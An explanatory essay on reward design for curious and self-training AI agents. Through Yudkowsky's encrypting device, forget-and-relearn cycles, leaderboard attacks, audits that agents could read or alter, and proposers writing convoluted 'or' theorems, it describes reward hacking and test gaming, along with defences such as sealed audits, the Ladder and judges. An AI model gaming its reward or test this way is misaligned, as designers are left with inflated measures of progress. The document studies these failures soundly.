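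The weights would also have to be chosen carefully. Suppose the device encrypts a book that the agent has already memorised. After decryption, the record contains the book's text, which has a positive weight, so the agent is rewarded for the saving although it has learned nothing from the text. To prevent this, the weights would have to account for why the data was originally hard to compress. Another option is to score progress only on a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent can neither choose nor inspect, so that it gets no reward for compressing sequences it orders for itself.

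Looks also has a separate objection to the theory of art, based on timing. Schmidhuber expects people to direct their attention to make the most progress. But experiments on people and animals suggest that they value a reward r after a delay t at roughly r/(1 + t), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way prefers 10 units in six days to 6 units in five days, because 10/7 is more than 6/6. On the fifth day, the same person takes the 6 units, because 10 units a day later are now worth only 5. Looks infers that people can't be trusted to pace their own enjoyment, so they prefer works that ration surprises for them, even when a more patient viewer could get more from something else.

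### Looking for the maximum

Yudkowsky used the encrypting device to illustrate a general mistake in proposing goals for an AI. Schmidhuber thought of science and art, saw that both improve compression, and expected an agent rewarded for compression progress to pursue them. In Arbital's account of the mistake, U is the measure the agent maximises and V is the designer's own standard of a good result. Among the options the designer considers, π₁ (doing science and art) scores highest on U and also does well on V. But the agent searches a larger set of options, and if that set contains an option π₀ with a higher U and a lower V, such as the encrypting device, the agent will choose π₀. The designer therefore has to show that nothing else raises U more than science does, not just that science raises U.

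Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers guesses about why people skip this step. They may look only for solutions they would be happy with themselves, just as someone with a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. They may fail to think of options that break the usual patterns of experience, or they may imagine an agent that wants a moderate amount of U and then stops. The article calls all of this psychologising and concedes that the first guess proves too much, because chess players manage to look for moves they hope their opponent won't make. The logical point doesn't depend on whether these guesses are right.

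Banning the device may not help for long. Arbital argues that when a designer penalises one bad option, the next-best option is often a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. For instance, a rule against encryption would still allow a machine that prints the digits of some obscure constant and later reveals the formula.

Yudkowsky also warns that an agent may behave well while it is weak and stop doing so when it can consider more options. The seed example supports this warning in theory. An agent that can't run the generator gets no reward from the device and will ignore it, so a designer who tests only such agents will see no sign of trouble. A more capable compressor can gain a million bits per seed from the same device.

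But this argument is about where the maximum lies, and an agent may never reach it. Schmidhuber notes that rewards can come long after the actions that earned them, because testing a compressor on a long history takes time. A learning agent would have to connect the work of building the device with a reward that arrives much later. Yudkowsky and Rayhawk offered thought experiments, and neither demonstrated the behaviour in a working agent. The argument is strongest for an agent that plans well and has no other goal, which is the kind of agent described in some later proposals to make curiosity an AI's purpose.

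### What Schmidhuber's papers answer

Neither MIRI's transcript nor Arbital's articles record how Schmidhuber answered at the Summit. He probably knew Rayhawk's version by 2010, since Looks thanks both men for helpful discussion. Schmidhuber's papers contain material for several replies, but none of them solves the problem.

Schmidhuber could reply that he never meant compression progress to be an agent's only goal. Arbital says his talk called it the "best and most moral" goal for an AI, but neither the New Atlantis's report of the talk nor *Driven by Compression Progress* contains that claim. The paper accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and it lets the designer combine curiosity with an external reward. This reply fairly corrects Arbital. But the paper concentrates on the case without external reward, for which it defines optimal "pure curiosity",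 and the objection applies fully to that case. Adding an external reward helps only if the designer weights the two rewards correctly. If a finished task and a saved bit each earn 1 point, revealing one seed that saves a million bits earns as much as finishing a million tasks.

He could also say that curiosity is a means to an end. His earlier paper *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) recommends figuring out how the world works in the hope that the knowledge will later bring external rewards. The device fails by that standard, because a used seed helps with nothing else. But this reply makes compression progress a proxy for useful knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Rayhawk had shown how to increase that proxy without gaining any useful knowledge.

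A third possible reply is that the agent would get bored. Schmidhuber expects an agent to lose interest in data that seems likely to stay incompressible, or that takes more effort to compress than other data. An agent that never saw a key would lose interest in an encrypted stream, but one that had learned to expect a key after every stream would keep watching, because the data is easy to compress once the key arrives.

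### Does recent progress predict more progress?

Another practical drawback of compression progress is that the agent finds out how much an object was worth only after learning from it. A system that generates its own training data needs some way to choose what to learn from beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether the progress an agent has already made on an object predicts how much remains.

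They consider the shortest description of an object that a program can turn back into the object within a given running time. As the permitted time grows, the length of this description stays level for a while and then drops whenever more computation exposes a new regularity. Their central quantity is the stagnation length s, the distance between the last drop and the present limit of the search. They prove that the probability of any further drop is roughly

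2^(−s)

so each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of another discovery. In their theory, neither the size of earlier drops nor their number matters much. An agent should therefore return to whatever gave it a breakthrough most recently. Many practical systems, including the one in the Minecraft study, go mainly by the size of the latest gain instead.

The theorem is far from practical. The bits of s refer to the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts, not to ordinary computing time, and this longest time grows faster than any computable function. The exponent also has an error term proportional to the logarithm of the object's length. For an object of a million bits, log₂ of the length is about 20, so the theorem implies very little about a stagnation of 10 or 20 bits.

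The amount of progress to expect depends enormously on what kinds of object the world contains. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the search has reached a limit of 100 bits on the scale used for s. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions:

- The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely. If another drop comes, it saves only about 2 bits on average.
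- The algorithmic prior assumes that objects are the outputs of randomly chosen programs, so objects with short descriptions are common. Another drop saves about 450 bits on average and is about 900 times as likely as under the length prior. Expected progress is therefore about 200,000 times as great.
- The speed prior also makes objects rarer if they take long to compute. It puts the chance of another drop at practically zero, because it implies that a fast program would already have found any better description.

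These figures all come from the same record of past progress, so an agent can't tell from that record alone how much is left to discover. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that the bleak result for the speed prior is partly due to the extreme running times in the theory.

The experiments tested the theory at realistic running times by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. There were about 120 million programs in 2-Tag, a system for rewriting strings, about 34 million in a cellular automaton called Rule 110, and about 2.3 billion in the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In all three, the average remaining progress was greatest just after a drop and shrank as more steps passed without another. Under the speed prior, the prospects for further progress were better than in the theory, especially in Rule 110. The results support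 the rule about recent progress for the outputs of very short programs, but the experiments included no learning agents, whose histories are a different kind of object.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect the rule to be incomplete. Weather, living things and the Mandelbrot set seem to offer one layer of regularity after another, and for such objects a long history of steady progress should count for more than the date of the last discovery. None of their three priors captures this. They suggest that an experienced agent would recognise what kind of object it is looking at and choose its prior accordingly. Looks used knowledge of the subject matter to decide what progress is worth, but this agent needs such knowledge even to predict how much progress there will be.

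They count an object as most interesting when it allows shorter descriptions of what the agent has already stored. A revealed key does that, but their main text does not discuss the encrypting device. They also assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the best description available for its running time, and the device violates this assumption. The generator with the right seed written into it is a short, fast program for the pseudorandom sequence. This program exists from the beginning, but the learner has no practical way to find it until the device reveals the seed. An agent that followed their advice to go where progress was most recent would keep returning to the device. It would be right to expect more progress there, since the next seed would bring another million bits.

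## Progress earned by forgetting, or by choosing the test

The agent gets such a high reward from the encrypting device because it is scored on data that it arranged for itself. One possible fix is to score it on a sealed audit instead. In their preprint of June 2026, Mittal and Gupta prove that the total reward of an agent scored this way can't exceed its real improvement on the audit. They also show that this guarantee easily fails. It no longer holds if the designer counts gains but not losses, scores the agent on its own data, lets it train on the test questions, or reports its exact score too often.

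### The telescoping sum

Let E(θ) be the average error that a model with settings θ makes on the audit. After each update the agent earns the fall in that error:

reward = E(θ_old) − E(θ_new)

The reward is signed, so the agent loses reward whenever its model gets worse. Over T updates the rewards add up to

[E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)] = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

The errors in between cancel, as they did in the three-source example. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Suppose the error goes from 1.0 to 0.7, back up to 0.9 and then down to 0.4. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The error has a lowest possible value, so the total reward has an upper limit.

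An agent can earn little progress on any part of the audit that consists of noise, because its error there can't fall below the randomness of the source, a limit that Mittal and Gupta call the entropy floor. The agent that wrongly expected heads nine times in ten could earn its 0.74 bits once. If it later forgot that the coin was fair, it would lose those bits before it could earn them again.

The algebra is elementary, and Mittal and Gupta checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The theorem's conditions are harder to meet. The test must stay the same throughout, and losses must count in full. The identity also applies only to an undiscounted sum, whereas many reinforcement-learning agents discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an agent that gains 1.0 now and loses 1.2 a hundred steps later collects a discounted total of about +0.56, even though its model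 ends up 0.2 worse than it started.

### The allowance for a finite test

A designer can't measure the error on a whole distribution and has to estimate it from a panel of n test questions. Let Δ be the largest gap between estimated and true error for any model the agent could reach. The intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only the first and last, and each is off by at most Δ. The measured progress therefore exceeds the true progress by at most 2Δ, however many updates the agent makes.

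For N models that someone has fixed before drawing the panel, with errors between 0 and R on each question, a standard result gives

Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Take 200 questions, 8,000 models, errors of up to 4.6 and a 5% chance of failure. Then Δ is 0.82 and the allowance is 1.64. A panel sixteen times as large would cut the allowance to 0.41. In an experiment with finite sets of models, Mittal and Gupta found that Δ shrank in proportion to n^(−0.527), close to the predicted n^(−0.5), though the formula overstated its size.

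The weak point is N, because a neural network has so many possible settings that some of them may fit the panel question by question and do badly on everything else. Δ can then be nearly as large as R, so the theorem, though still true, no longer rules anything out.

### Counting only the gains

A designer might replace every negative reward with zero because punishing an agent for temporary setbacks seems harsh. The agent can then keep earning reward by moving back and forth between a good state and a worse one, since it is rewarded each time it relearns and never penalised for forgetting.

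To see how much the rule matters, suppose the agent in the example above reaches an error of 0.4, then repeats the following cycle ten times: it lets the error rise to 0.9 and brings it back down.

| What the agent earns | Total after the first three updates | Total after ten more cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gains only | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Absolute change | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Mittal and Gupta ran such a cycle with a real model. The signed total was −0.072, so the model ended slightly worse than it began, but counting only the gains gave +1.417. The average difference between the two totals was 1.49, with the same sign in all 20 runs. Because the researchers drove the cycle themselves, the experiment shows a fault in how progress is counted, but not how readily a learning agent would discover it.

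An agent may not need to discover anything to show progress, because networks forget even when forgetting isn't rewarded. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) finds that language models in reinforcement learning can lose the ability to solve problems they had already mastered, within a single training run and with no change in the mix of problems. Some training methods may make this more likely by skipping problems the model always solves and concentrating on those it sometimes solves. If a trainer counted only gains, every recovery would look like new learning.

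### Robots that practise what they forget

Some robotics researchers deliberately use the rule in the last row of the table. Baranes and Oudeyer built robots that set their own goals, such as a point for the arm to reach (*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, 2013). The robot divides its possible goals into regions. For each region, it compares its competence in the older half of its recent attempts with its competence in the newer half. The region's interest is the size of the change, whether competence rose or fell, and the robot usually picks its next goal from an interesting region.

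They take the absolute value for much the same reason as Chartouny and colleagues. A robot can lose a skill, for instance when part of its body breaks, and it should then try the skill again to find out whether it can recover it. A robot that counted only gains would have no particular reason to do so.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm with four kinds of task, which were reaching, pushing a cube, placing it somewhere and stacking it on another. In a tenth of its episodes the agent tests itself. Its progress on a task, LP, is its success rate over the latest batch of tests minus its success rate over the batch before. With N tasks, it chooses task i with probability

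ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|

The first term keeps every task available for practice, including those on which the agent's skill seems not to be changing. In one run, the arm's skill at placing the cube dropped after about 80,000 episodes, while it was training on other tasks. The drop raised the absolute progress for that task, and the agent went back to practising it.

A single run is weak evidence, so Colas and colleagues also introduced a fault by shifting the perceived position of one cube. Their agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose tasks at random. This is good evidence for following progress in some form, but weaker evidence for using its absolute value, because the comparison didn't include an agent that used signed progress or counted only gains.

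In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* by Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), a teacher program chooses obstacle courses for a separate student, a simulated walker. The teacher scores each course by |r_new − r_old|, where r_new is the student's reward on it and r_old is its reward on the most similar earlier course. A student with short legs, for which most courses were impossible, mastered 14.9% of the test courses. This was significantly better than with random courses, though a curriculum designed by hand reached more than 20%. The test courses were fixed and separate from the teacher's score, so these results show real learning.

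The score itself is less trustworthy. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) points out that the score can be high without real progress, because a student whose reward rises from very low to low may not have improved its policy. Random variation between attempts also raises the score, which is the same problem that absolute values caused with the noisy television.

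Used as a reward, absolute progress would encourage an agent to forget and relearn skills more than counting only gains would, because it rewards the loss as well as the recovery. But the arm in *CURIOUS* never receives it as a reward. The arm's policy gets 0 for reaching a goal and −1 otherwise, so forgetting a skill lowers its reward. Absolute progress only determines what the arm practises next. Practising a lost skill tends to restore it, after which the measure falls and the agent moves on.

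The teacher that Portelas and colleagues built comes closer to the danger, because its reward is absolute progress. But it learns which courses have produced high rewards recently, and can't plan several lessons ahead. If practice on one task erased the student's skill at another, a teacher trained to maximise absolute progress over the whole of training could alternate between the two and be rewarded for every fall and rise in skill. It seems safer to use absolute progress to direct practice and signed progress to judge the result.

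### Scoring progress on the agent's own data

If the test changes from one update to the next, the errors in between no longer cancel. Mittal and Gupta prove this with a model that has two separate skills. The audit tests only the skill that matters, but the agent practises the other and is scored on it, so it can earn reward at every step while the audited skill decays.

In their experiment, progress scored on the agent's own stream of training data totalled between 29 and 30. Over the same updates, the error on the sealed audit fell by only 0.72 to 0.74, so the stream score overstated progress by a factor of about 40. They capped the error on any question at about 4.6, so no fixed test could have shown an improvement of 29.

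The overstatement is more likely to come from scoring a model on the examples it has just trained on than from the agent's choice of data. Over 5,000 updates, a scoring discrepancy of about 0.006 per update is enough to produce the whole excess. Mittal and Gupta also varied how strongly the stream was biased, from 0 to 1, and the overstatement was about 40-fold at both 0 and 0.5. The stream did visible damage only at 1, where the audit result turned slightly negative.

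This bias also appears in older work. Graves and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used several measures of progress to choose what a network should train on next. One was prediction gain, which *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019) defines as the fall in the network's error on an example when it trains on that example. This is the usual formula for learning progress. *A bandit approach to curriculum generation for automatic speech recognition* (2021) notes that prediction gain is a biased estimate of improvement on the whole task, and that measuring the error on a fresh example from the same task removes the bias.

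Yet Graves and colleagues found that prediction gain generally worked best. The two findings are compatible. Choosing between tasks only requires a ranking, and a ranking survives if the bias is similar for every task. Adding up the gains is another matter, because the bias adds up too. (They also tried several measures of complexity gain, which look for an increase in the information stored in the network's weights. According to *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward*, a measure that rewarded the network for making its weights smaller did worse than choosing tasks at random.)

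Measuring progress on a fresh example solves only part of the problem. The agent still picks the task, and an accurate measurement on that task doesn't show what the agent has lost on others.

### Learning the test instead of the subject

A fixed test can also fail if the agent learns the questions. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 questions. Its measured progress was +2.39, but its error on fresh questions rose by 1.50. Measured progress therefore exceeded progress on fresh questions by nearly 3.9, so Δ must have been at least 1.9 for this model and panel, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

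An agent can also overfit a test without seeing the questions, as long as it sees its scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so there was nothing to learn. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored more than 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The held-out data was no longer an independent test because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

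*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an even simpler attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, a rough calculation gives a final score of about 61% on those answers. On any other questions, the vote would be no better than guessing.

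Mittal and Gupta tried a similar attack on their own audit. The attacker could query scores on a panel of 200 questions 8,000 times and use each score to choose its next model. When the designer released exact scores from the same panel, measured progress exceeded progress on fresh questions by an average of 3.24. The gap was above their threshold of 1.64 in all 20 runs.

The theorem still holds despite the attack. The formula for Δ gives a threshold of 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance, but this attacker built its models from earlier scores. It could have reached far more than 8,000 models, so the true allowance was larger too. A designer who counted only the models the agent submitted would badly underestimate the risk.

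They repeated the attack with four restrictions on the release of scores:

| How the designer releases scores | Excess over progress on fresh questions |
|---|---|
| Exact score, same panel | 3.24 |
| Fresh subsample of questions | 1.37 |
| Ladder | 0.00 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 |
| One release only | 0.00 |

All four kept the attacker below the threshold, though fresh subsampling did so by a fairly small margin. A larger panel also helped. Without any restriction, the attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 questions and in none with 3,200 or more.

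Blum and Hardt proposed a method for competitions called the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Error can fall by that margin only a limited number of times, so participants learn little about the hidden answers however many entries they submit. In the worst case, the error of the Ladder's scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while on an ordinary leaderboard the attack can produce an error that grows with the square root. Rounding scores works on a similar principle, but the rounding has to be coarse. Blum and Hardt show that rounding to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, gives almost no protection.

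Dwork and colleagues offer another method, Thresholdout, which compares a model's results on the training and held-out data. If the results are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it reports the held-out result with random noise added, and after a set number of these noisy reports it gives no more results. In their experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the accuracy, although they used looser settings than their proof requires.

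These defences work by withholding information that an honest learner also needs. Under the Ladder, an agent that improves by less than the margin gets no reward until its small gains add up to the margin. A single score at the end of training can't guide the training. The comparison measured how much the attacker gained under each method, but not how well an agent could learn from the information that remained.

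The Ladder also assumes that submissions from the same participant can be identified. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to control its error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An agent that could query the audit through many copies of itself, each with its own scoring history, would pose the same problem.

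Blum and Hardt found little overfitting of this kind in 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their best one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. An agent trained to maximise the score has no reason to limit itself this way.

### Does the audited reward help an agent learn?

A reward that is hard to fake might still be a poor guide to what to practise. To test this, Mittal and Gupta trained a model on puzzles that required transforming one coloured grid into another. Of the 32 puzzle families, 24 followed a learnable rule and 8 were pure noise. A scheduler chose which family to practise at each of 5,000 steps, and the researchers varied only the reward that guided it. For comparison, they also tested uniform random choice and an oracle built to avoid the noise families.

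| What guided practice | Accuracy | Error on the audit | Practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.391 | 1.728 | 0% |
| Audited progress | 0.387 | 1.748 | 21.9% |
| Uniform choice | 0.376 | 1.773 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 1.751 | 25.1% |
| Curiosity module | 0.347 | 1.808 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 1.845 | 50.4% |

Prediction error did about as badly as the noisy television example would suggest. Audited progress came closest to the oracle. It beat uniform choice by only 0.011, though with 20 runs per method that lead is unlikely to be luck. The oracle itself beat uniform choice by only 0.015, so this test left little room for any reward to improve on uniform choice.

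Audited progress finished practically level with random network distillation on audit error, the quantity it bases its reward on. The difference was 0.003, while results for each method varied by about 0.012 from run to run.

Mittal and Gupta admit that the lead in accuracy is narrow, and treat the reduction in practice on noise as the more robust result. They stress that audited progress spent less than half as much practice on noise as prediction error did. But uniform choice, which ignores rewards, also spent less than half as much, and its share of practice on noise was only about three percentage points higher than that of audited progress.

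The curiosity module gave less of its practice to noise than any method except the oracle, yet it learned less than uniform choice did. Avoiding noise is evidently not enough, and the module's scheduler may have divided the remaining practice badly among the learnable families. The theorem limits the total reward but doesn't determine how a scheduler should respond to it. The experiment is decent evidence against rewarding prediction error, but only modest evidence that a sealed audit makes an agent learn faster.

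### What the audit leaves out

A sealed audit does deal with encrypted data. The designer fixes the test before the agent builds its device, so the test doesn't include the device's sequences, and learning their keys doesn't improve any prediction that counts. If the agent forgets something useful in the meantime, it loses reward. Even if the audit did contain an encrypted sequence whose key the agent could obtain, the agent would be rewarded for it only once, and the ceiling on its total reward would still hold.

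But the same rule withholds reward for discoveries that the designer didn't foresee. An agent that worked out the law of gravity would earn nothing for it unless the audit included falling objects or something else that the law helps to predict. The designer of an audit has to decide which data are important before the agent starts, as Looks did for his agent. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that an audit may not capture everything its users care about, and they call their result "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee."

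The audit also measures prediction error, which an overconfident model can reduce just by becoming less confident, without getting more answers right. When Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence in this way, its error changed but all its answers stayed the same. Better-calibrated confidence is a real improvement in prediction, but it doesn't help someone who only wants more puzzles solved.

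A fixed audit also stops providing reward once the agent has mastered it, so the designer of a long-lived agent will want to replace it from time to time. That can bring the forgetting cycle back. Suppose the designer alternates between tests A and B, and the model is too small to retain both subjects. The agent learns A, forgets it without penalty while B is the test, and is rewarded for learning it again when A returns. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the old questions when adding new ones.

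Finally, the theorem assumes that the audit stays sealed. An agent that can read the questions can memorise them, as the model with the 24-question panel did, and one that can alter the questions or the scoring program can give itself almost any reward. In the attack that Mittal and Gupta staged, the attacker could only request scores. Keeping a more capable agent away from the test files is a computer security problem that their proof does not address.

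## Task generators rewarded for the right difficulty

Trainers of language models have begun to use one model, the proposer, to write practice tasks for another, the solver. The proposer earns reward when the solver succeeds at a task sometimes but not always. The goal is a solver that can solve problems it couldn't before, and the proxy is a suitable level of difficulty. In a long experiment on mathematical proofs, a proposer rewarded this way gradually began writing convoluted statements that did little to help with the problems its designers cared about. Even so, the solver learned more than it did without a proposer.

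### Levels for simulated games

Researchers first used this idea to build levels for simulated games. A program that earned reward whenever the player failed would soon build mazes with no exit. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by rewarding regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent actually gets. A maze with no exit has zero regret because no agent could do better. But the best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its score instead:

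estimated regret = second agent's score − first agent's score

If the second agent solves a maze 80% of the time and the first solves it 30% of the time, the estimate is 0.5. If both solve it 30% of the time, the estimate is zero, even though a better agent might solve it every time. The estimate therefore misses anything that neither agent has learned.

Prioritized Level Replay, from about the same time, keeps a store of levels instead of training a level builder. It returns most often to the levels where the agent's predictions of its own score were furthest off. Later work treated measures of this kind as estimates of regret too.

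Rutherford and colleagues, who argued for the learnability score p(1 − p), tested whether the estimates in use tracked either regret or learnability. The theory was about regret, but they found that the estimates the programs maximised mostly followed the agent's success rate, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Choosing levels directly by their learnability score worked better in several environments where the agent either succeeds or fails.

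### Two rewards for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model play both proposer and solver, without any problems written by people. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model has to work out the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python also checks the solver's answers. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns

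reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise 0

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started from two copies of one model and had the proposer write mathematics questions in ordinary language, with no program to check the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

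reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The three formulas reward quite different tasks:

| Share of attempts that count as correct | Learnability score | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula actually favours the hardest task that the solver manages at least once. Chance softens this somewhat. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes eight attempts, it fails all eight with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then earns nothing. The average reward is

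(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A proposer that maximises this reward will aim for tasks that the solver fails about three times in four.

R-Zero's formula has a worse problem, because p̂ measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose a question is so badly worded that the solver picks between two answers at random, like the coin in the three-source example. The more common answer will make up about 62% of its ten answers on average, and the proposer will earn about 0.75 out of 1.

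Absolute Zero tries to filter out random programs by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program that returns heads or tails at random will still pass half the time. The check also can't exclude deterministic programs that are so complicated that the solver can only guess their output.

### How good the tasks were

Both systems improved their solvers. Zhao and colleagues' training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice tasks were about programs. These benchmarks are separate from the proposer's reward, so the gain is real learning and not just a higher score on the proxy.

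Task variety also mattered. Zhao and colleagues normally showed the proposer some of its earlier tasks and asked for something different. When they used a fixed prompt instead, the solver's mathematics score fell by about 5 points. In R-Zero, removing the penalty for repetition lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

R-Zero's official answers, which are set by the solver's majority vote, became less accurate as training went on. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the share that agreed with a much stronger model fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The proposer was writing harder questions, and the majority vote was less often right about them. By the third round, more than a third of the answers used to train the solver were probably wrong.

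Huang and colleagues try to limit the damage by keeping only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. Very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its official answer is unreliable. Without this filter, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points lower on mathematics and 4.5 points lower on general reasoning. But by the binomial formula, about 89% of questions on which the solver is guessing between two answers would still pass the filter.

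The solver's own scores eventually fell too. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 42.6 before training to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after successive rounds, then dropped to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started at 16.8, peaked at 27.4 after one round, and later fell to about 25. Larger models began to decline later. Wrong answers may be part of the cause, but the 4-billion-parameter model still improved slightly in the third round, when the answers were least accurate according to VentureBeat's figures.

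### A long run in theorem proving

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that earlier methods stop improving because the proposer learns to exploit its reward. They thought other researchers had rarely noticed this because earlier training runs were too short, so they trained for much longer. They also had the solver write proofs for Lean, the proof checker that Mittal and Gupta used, so that a wrong answer couldn't count as right.

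The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements, called targets, ranging from school to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 statements that a program had translated into Lean, then removed those that a language model judged unprovable because of translation errors. The solver and the proposer were separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained on Lean.

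In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target still unsolved, the proposer writes a related statement that should be easier, and the solver attempts that eight times as well. A third copy of the model acts as a judge of the proposer's statements. The proposer earns

reward = (1 − s) × judge's score

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. It earns nothing if the solver never succeeds, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The judge awards up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, the score is zero.

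Bailey and colleagues then removed the judge, so that the proposer earned reward only for difficulty. Its statements degenerated, and many ended in a string of alternatives, such as "x = 2, or x is greater than 7, or y is negative". Fewer than 10% of the targets have an "or" in the conclusion, but the share among the proposer's statements rose to nearly 100% according to the paper's text, or to over 80% according to its graph's caption. The proposer's conclusions also grew to almost ten times the average length of the targets' conclusions.

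A plausible reason is that adding an "or" clause can't make a true statement false. The proposer gets no reward for a statement the solver can't prove, so it needs a way to make statements harder while keeping them provable. Extra alternatives make a statement longer and more confusing, but at least one of them is still provable.

After about 4 million attempted proofs, the proposer without a judge began to produce far more statements that the solver could sometimes prove. This scored well on the proxy and gave the solver more material to train on, but the solver proved fewer targets than it did when the proposer had a judge.

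### How much the exploit cost

To estimate how many targets each method would eventually solve, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far, R(C) is the share of targets solved at least once, and R₀ is that share at the start. C_mid and B determine where the curve rises and how steeply. The important number is A, the ceiling that the curve approaches as attempts increase.

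| Method | What the proposer sees | What the proposer earns reward for | Result on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | An unsolved target | Difficulty and the judge's score | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No judge | An unsolved target | Difficulty | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | An unsolved target | Nothing, as it isn't trained | Better than no proposer, worse than no judge |
| No target shown | A general request for a theorem | Difficulty | No better than no proposer |
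| No proposer | – | – | Ceiling of about 60–63% |

The last figure is approximate because Bailey and colleagues call the full method's ceiling "7% higher" without saying whether they mean percentage points.

The ceilings alone are weak evidence that the judge helps, because they differ by only 1.6 points with and without it, or about 53 targets. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full method's curve to random halves of the data, its ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the ceiling by 1.6%, as much as the gap. These refits also reuse a single run, so they don't show how much the ceiling would vary between runs.

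The curves are somewhat better evidence. The version with the judge had solved more targets at every stage of training, including before the proposer began producing many of its long "or" statements, so the collapse can't explain the whole lead.

Training without the judge still clearly beat training with no proposer. On the figures above, exploiting the reward removed between a quarter and a little over a third of what the proposer had added to the ceiling. The statements were ugly and the proposer had largely stopped doing what its designers wanted, but some of its output was still useful practice.

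The proposer that was never shown a target is the clearest case of satisfying the proxy without learning. It could choose any subject and produced plenty of theorems of the right difficulty, but they did not help with the targets. Showing the proposer an unsolved target apparently mattered much more than having a judge, because it limited how far the tasks could stray from the goal.

Freezing the proposer also stops it from learning to exploit its reward. But the solver soon mastered the tasks the frozen proposer could generate, and useful ones became scarce. Rewarding the proposer was still worthwhile, even when some of its tasks were junk.

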